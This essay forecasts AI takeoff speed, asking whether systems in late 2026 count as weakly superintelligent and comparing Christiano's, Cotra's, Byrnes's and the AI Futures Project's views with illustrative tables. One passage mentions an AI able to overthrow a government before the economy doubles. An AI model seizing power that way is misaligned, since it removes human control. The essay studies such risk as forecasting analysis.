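In early December 2026, the best systems would meet some of these conditions, but they are almost certainly not superhuman in all five domains. In mathematics, the formally checked solution to the invariant subspace problem is enough to meet the standard. They probably also meet the standard for everyday work, despite their mistakes about voting rules.

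A second superhuman domain is harder to establish. Programming is the most likely candidate, but impressive projects don't show how a system would do in a controlled comparison with leading programmers. Even a system that scored 98% would pass only if the specialists averaged below 88%, and the standard errors would lower that threshold further, so the tasks have to be hard enough for the best people to fail often. The same system would also have to pass in both domains. The model that solved the invariant subspace problem is internal, so outside testers would need Anthropic's permission to test it.

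The condition about the self-improvement loop would also remain unsettled. METR examined only Anthropic, and its public assessment doesn't include a series of software doubling times corrected for growth in staff and chips. The question as written would therefore not resolve yes today, though small changes to the wording would give a different result.

| Version of the question | Ability | Loop | Result in early December 2026 |
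|---|---|---|---|
| One domain is enough, and testers assume there is no loop unless someone shows otherwise | Met in mathematics | Assumed absent | Yes |
| Two domains, with one hour per task for the specialists, and the same assumption about the loop | Probably met in mathematics and programming | Assumed absent | Probably yes |
| The question as written | Shown only in mathematics | Not checked | Not yes |
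| The question as written, but with teams of specialists using current software | Not shown in a second domain, and harder to meet | Not checked | Not yes |

Assuming that there is no recursive self-improvement would make the question easier to settle, but it would reward secrecy, because a company could keep the answer at yes by refusing to let evaluators in. If the question instead requires evaluators to verify this, weak superintelligence could come and go without the question ever resolving yes. A forecast on this stricter version depends partly on AI progress and partly on whether anyone will pay for the tests and get access to the data.

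## How the definition changes takeoff forecasts

Suppose AI becomes weakly superintelligent in 2026, fully automates AI research in 2029 and reaches full superintelligence in 2030. A forecaster who measures takeoff from the first event will report four years, while one who measures from the automation of AI research will report one. The first may call this takeoff slow and the second may call it fast, even though they agree on what happens and when.

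### One history on several clocks

"Slow" and "fast" also need a scale. In Bostrom's 2014 book, as AI Impacts summarises it, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. On that scale, four years and one year are both moderate.

Takeoff speed can also be measured by world economic output instead of AI's abilities. Under a test Christiano proposed in 2018, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast otherwise. The table shows two hypothetical economies in which the same three events could occur. In one, businesses adopt each new system as soon as it works. In the other, the most capable systems stay inside laboratories until 2030.

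| Start of year | World output, early adoption | World output, late adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 100 |
| 2027 | 106 | 103 |
| 2028 | 118 | 106 |
| 2029 | 142 | 110 |
| 2030 | 185 | 116 |
| 2031 | 265 | 140 |
| 2032 | 560 | 300 |

AI has the same abilities on the same dates in both columns, and output first doubles within a year during 2031 in both. Takeoff is slow with early adoption because output has already more than doubled over the previous four years, from 106 to 265. With late adoption it is fast, because output has risen only from 103 to 140.

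Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, prefers to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft would make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. On the fast view, AI improves itself for some months while physical technology barely changes, and then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months or even days. On the slow view, AI progress can't become self-reinforcing until machines also do the physical work of making chips and power plants, so the change takes years and is visible much earlier. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the risks of AI expect no takeoff at all, because they think automating science would speed up research only modestly.

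Cotra also notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a mild version of it in mind, which makes the takeoff that follows look longer. Measuring takeoff from weak superintelligence also makes it look longer, since a system can qualify with a clear lead in only two domains. A forecaster can avoid this problem by giving both intervals, which in the invented history are three years from weak superintelligence to automated research and one more year to full superintelligence.

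### A takeoff that is hard by definition

The choice of terms can even make takeoff instantaneous. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, counts an agent as generally intelligent only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, a test that people fail. One of his examples comes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argues that a child whose million optic nerve fibres were reconnected in random order would never learn to see as well as other people do.

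An AGI in Yampolskiy's sense would have every ability of a superintelligence, so he treats the two as the same. He concludes that the debate about takeoff speed "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions", where "hard" means very fast.

If AGI and superintelligence are the same by definition, the passage from one to the other takes no time, however fast or slowly AI improves. If AI took three centuries to rise from human level to superintelligence, the definition would place those centuries before AGI, in the stretch that starts with what Yampolskiy calls human-level AI. The conclusion that the passage takes no time therefore doesn't predict how fast takeoff will be, because it would hold at any speed.

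Yampolskiy also infers that people will face superintelligence sooner and have less control over it. Those are claims about the world, so they need evidence beyond a definition. His paper does make a relevant empirical claim, that once AI can learn a domain, it quickly goes from below human ability to far above it. The rise in FrontierMath Tier 4 scores from about 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months supports this. Chess is a counterexample, because programs took roughly four decades to go from making beginners' mistakes to beating the world champion.

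The definition of "weakly superintelligent" excludes a self-sustaining loop of self-improvement, so while the term applies, progress can't be feeding on itself fast enough to run away. This is true whether the period of weak superintelligence lasts three weeks or thirty years, so it would be a mistake to infer a slow takeoff from the definition. How long the period lasts and what follows depend on facts about AI and the economy.

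### Powerful AI before very powerful AI

Christiano expects a slow takeoff, in the sense of his test, because a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one. If the worse version is almost as useful, it will change the world first. AI that could make the world economy grow by 50% a year should therefore come before AI that could make it grow by 100%, probably by years rather than months or decades. Very powerful AI would then arrive in a world that less powerful AI had already transformed.

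Christiano accepts that nuclear weapons were a large exception, because explosives suddenly became thousands of times more powerful. He found the strongest objection to be the example of chimpanzees, whose brains resemble ours but who build almost nothing. If an AI slightly below the critical level were like a chimpanzee, it would have little use, and the next improvement would come as a shock. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas companies train every generation of AI to be useful.

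Economic history gives his test some support. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found only two likely cases, between 10,000 and 4000 BC and between 4000 and 3000 BC. A fast takeoff would therefore break a pattern that has held for about five thousand years. But estimates of ancient output are very rough, and no technology in those five thousand years could replace human thought.

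A takeoff can pass Christiano's test and still feel fast. The forum post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* considers AI that is a perfect substitute for human workers and triples its output every year. If human output stays constant, total output grows as follows.

| Year | AI output relative to human output | Growth in total output over the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | – |
| 2 | 4% | 2% |
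| 3 | 11% | 7% |
| 4 | 33% | 20% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 6 | 300% | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between years 1 and 5, and ordinary growth in what people produce would make up the small shortfall, so the takeoff counts as slow. Yet a finance minister who first noticed something unusual at 7% growth would have only two years before the year in which the economy doubled.

A weakly superintelligent period that lasts for years fits Christiano's view well if AI is also transforming the economy. If such systems existed for a decade while output grew at its usual pace, that would count against his argument, because fairly powerful AI would have had much less effect than he expected. A forecaster who sees weak superintelligence should therefore become more confident in Christiano's view only as growth picks up.

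Output is not yet growing fast enough to double in four years, which requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. Suppose the first one-year doubling begins at the end of 2028. If growth was about 3% in both 2025 and 2026, output would have to grow by about 37% in both 2027 and 2028 for takeoff to count as slow.

Christiano now thinks superintelligence could come even sooner. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview, he gives it about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if developers don't slow down. His main reason, quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that automation could rapidly increase the quality and quantity of labour in AI research. In a Toronto lecture in November 2026, Christiano argued that AI had produced more progress in mathematics during October than in the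 previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He thinks machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but also attracts far more investment, according to *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Scott, 2026).

Superintelligence by late 2027, followed quickly by a one-year doubling of output, would be a fast takeoff under Christiano's test. This doesn't mean he has reversed himself, since he once put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%. That is close to his current one in three, though the two figures refer to different events. Mowshowitz says that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano now describes is very close to the one Christiano might have described in 2016.

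The test has a weakness that matters more if superintelligence is near. Christiano now worries about AI that could overthrow a government, and such an AI wouldn't have to double world output first. If it took over while the economy was still growing at 5%, neither doubling would have happened, and the test couldn't classify the takeoff as slow or fast.

### A sharp takeoff without a loop

*Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 essay by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, describes the classic "foom" scenario, in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, with very little computing power, through recursive self-improvement. Byrnes expects something close to this, with a similarly sharp takeoff, even without the self-improvement.

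Byrnes points out that people invented farming, science and rockets with essentially the same brain design. He infers that there is a fairly simple learning method that AI researchers have not yet found. Once they found it, they would need little further research to reach superintelligence, because the system could learn each field for itself. He also guesses that a human-level system would run on roughly one consumer graphics card, in which case the world already has enough hardware for a great many copies.

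Superintelligence could arrive without a recursive self-improvement loop, which is a serious problem for anyone reassured by the absence of one. An evaluator could correctly find that the feedback from AI to AI research was too weak to sustain itself, and still be surprised a month later by a superintelligence to which that feedback had contributed almost nothing. The weakly superintelligent period would end because AI had become superhuman in virtually all domains.

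Critics reply that incomplete versions of the new method would come first and would be useful enough to attract money and attention. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make a lot of money, but he gives examples of ideas that someone could have had much earlier, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. The suitcase example shows that people can overlook a simple idea for decades, but it is weaker evidence about AI, where many well-funded researchers are looking for this sort of improvement.

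Byrnes thinks weak superintelligence isn't a necessary stage before takeoff. Language models might reach it or plateau first, but in either case he thinks a different kind of system would produce the takeoff. He measures the time from when the basic method is widely known to the technological singularity, and expects it to be less than two years. The weakly superintelligent period could last until someone discovers the method, and forecasters could infer almost nothing from its length about what happens next.

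Christiano once argued that commercial success should count against views like this. Suppose someone who expects a fast takeoff thinks AI's economic impact before takeoff will be between $10 million and $10 trillion a year, with every tenfold step in that range equally likely. Each step that AI passes without a takeoff then makes the view less probable. The leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year in December 2025, according to the AI Futures Project, so AI has already passed more than half of the six steps. Byrnes answered that he had never made such a prediction, and that his view of takeoff has no more to do with language model revenue than plate tectonics does.

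He is right about revenue. But he also expected language models to plateau at a level where they mainly help skilled people rather than replace them, though he stressed that he could easily be wrong. Events in 2026 have made that plateau look less likely. Suppose someone began with a 50% belief in a plateau, and thought AI had a 20% chance of settling a decades-old mathematical problem by now if there was a plateau and a 60% chance if there wasn't. After the invariant subspace result, their belief in a plateau should fall to 25%.

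The rest of Byrnes's view may still be right, because a better learning method could exist even if language models never plateau. Language models that are good at research might also help people find such a method sooner.

### Takeoff through automated research

The AI Futures Project expects automated AI research to drive takeoff, so its forecasts depend on how much progress in AI research speeds up further research. In December 2025, Lifland gave probabilities for how long AI would take to get from the Automated Coder to artificial superintelligence. The figures in the last row follow from the others.

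| Time from Automated Coder to artificial superintelligence | Model with Lifland's settings | Lifland's overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one year | 26% | 30% |
| One to three years | 17% | 30% |
| More than three years, or never | 57% | 40% |

Lifland expected a faster takeoff than the model predicted, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He also thought that companies with a huge supply of AI researchers could switch to research that needs fewer chips. Kokotajlo used the same model and trusted its takeoff forecasts less than its timeline forecasts.

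In the fastest simulations, better research taste alone makes each doubling of capability quicker than the last, even with no additional chips, because AI's skill at choosing experiments improves faster than good experiments become harder to find. In the slowest simulations, that skill improves too slowly to keep up, and progress stalls.

The project's November forecasts suggest a shorter takeoff, though they concern different milestones. Suppose one of the forecasters gives the Superhuman AI Researcher a 75% chance of arriving before 2028 and Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 50% chance. If the second never arrives before the first, then it also arrives before 2028 in two thirds of the cases where the first does. The gap between them in those cases would be less than fourteen months, because neither existed when the group made the forecasts.

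Lifland and colleagues also report on Tom Davidson's toy model, in which superintelligence arrives in about a year. That result holds only if software improvements alone are enough to make progress accelerate. Davidson regards this as an open question, so a forecaster who thinks it has a 50% chance of being true should give the one-year figure only 50% weight.

In the project's view, AI goes through a weakly superintelligent period on the way to automated research. In the fast simulations, the period ends at about the time the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives, which the forecasters now expect in 2027. In the stalled ones, it continues until the company has more chips. Because both kinds of simulation include this period, observing it in 2026 would not show which kind is more accurate. The time software takes to double in efficiency would be a better test. If it had not shortened a year after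 the Superhuman AI Researcher arrived, the fast simulations would look much less likely.

Kokotajlo debated the same issue with the AI researcher Ege Erdil in late November. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that takes AI past every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, and Erdil puts it at about 20%. The two agreed that this is not a huge difference. But Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so on his view a weakly superintelligent period that began in 2026 could well last more than a decade. Erdil still expects fast progress. He thinks that by next year AI will be able to beat any computer game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

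### If acceleration compounds

In November 2026, Cotra gave the shortest of these forecasts. She said that if the acceleration METR found at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The acceleration compounds only if it causes further acceleration. Cotra calls it a reasonable default to expect researchers to speed up more and more as AI improves. Staff at Anthropic estimate a twelvefold gain, so a researcher there may already do in a month what used to take a year.

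An illustration, which is not Cotra's calculation, shows how much depends on the strength of this effect. It assumes that METR's finding means Anthropic made two years of progress, at the old pace, in the past twelve months. It also assumes that superintelligence is eight years away at that old pace, a distance that can be divided into four two-year blocks.

| Speed of each block relative to the one before | Time to superintelligence |
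|---|---|
| 0.9 times (progress slows) | 63 months |
| 1 time (no further acceleration) | 48 months |
| 1.2 times | 31 months |
| 1.4 times | 22 months |
| 2 times | 11 months |

If every block goes twice as fast as the last, the four blocks take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months. Only this row is consistent with superintelligence within a year. But a pace that has doubled once also fits every other row, since we can't tell from one doubling whether there will be another. The distance of eight years is also a guess, but the result in the fastest row depends almost entirely on the assumption about compounding. Even with a distance of twenty years, that row would still take just under a year.

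Cotra describes her model of research as very simple and her estimate of a tenfold gain in labour as "very uncertain", and she hadn't seen METR's redacted evidence. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, shares her alarm but reads her use of "naively" as acknowledging that the extrapolation is oversimplified.

Others expect fast progress without adopting the one-year figure. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) thinks that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a few months to a couple of years. He then expects enough progress in a single year for AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly by 2027. Mowshowitz considers superintelligence in 2027 a realistic possibility but worries that some people now treat it as the baseline.

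According to Cotra's extrapolation, the world is in a weakly superintelligent period now and will leave it by about November 2027, so this is the easiest of these forecasts to test. If AI progress at the leading companies at the end of 2027 is still only about twice as fast as it used to be, the acceleration hasn't compounded as the extrapolation requires. Progress at three or four times the old pace would be harder to interpret, because it could fit either the rows for 1.2 and 1.4 or a strong effect that started late.

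### What 2026 can show

Nearly everyone in this debate could have expected some AI to be superhuman at mathematics before AI was superhuman at everything, so the current existence of such systems is weak evidence about takeoff. The length of time between those two stages is much better evidence.

The next table applies this to simplified versions of four views, using invented numbers. Each view has a starting probability of 25%. The chance of weak superintelligence by 2026 is 80% on the plateau view and 96% on the others. Once the period has begun, the chance that it lasts through 2028 is 90% on the gradual view, 85% on the plateau view, 30% on the view that automated research leads to a fast takeoff, and 5% on the view that acceleration compounds strongly.

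| Simplified view | At the start | After the period begins | If it lasts through 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI transforms the economy gradually | 25% | 26% | 46% |
| Language models plateau, then a new method causes a jump | 25% | 22% | 36% |
| Automated research leads to a fast takeoff | 25% | 26% | 15% |
| Acceleration compounds strongly from now on | 25% | 26% | 3% |

The beginning of the period hardly changes the probabilities, but two more years of it would nearly eliminate the last view. Those two years would also make the plateau view more probable, and that view allows for a very sharp takeoff at any time. In this example, the probability of a sudden jump would then be more than a third, even though someone who had lived through a long, calm period might feel sure that takeoff would be slow.

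Economic growth would help distinguish the two views at the top of the table. Growth of 20% in world output in 2028 would strongly support the gradual view, since such growth is unlikely if language models plateau, while growth of 3% would favour the plateau view. Sales figures for AI companies are weaker evidence. Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled, and part of the answer may be that revenue depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers change their habits.

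A deliberate slowdown would make these forecasts harder to judge. Christiano wants laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, and Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If either happened, AI might remain weakly superintelligent through 2028 because people chose to keep it there. The last column of the table would then no longer apply, and a forecaster who used it anyway would wrongly treat the policy's success as proof that the danger had been small.
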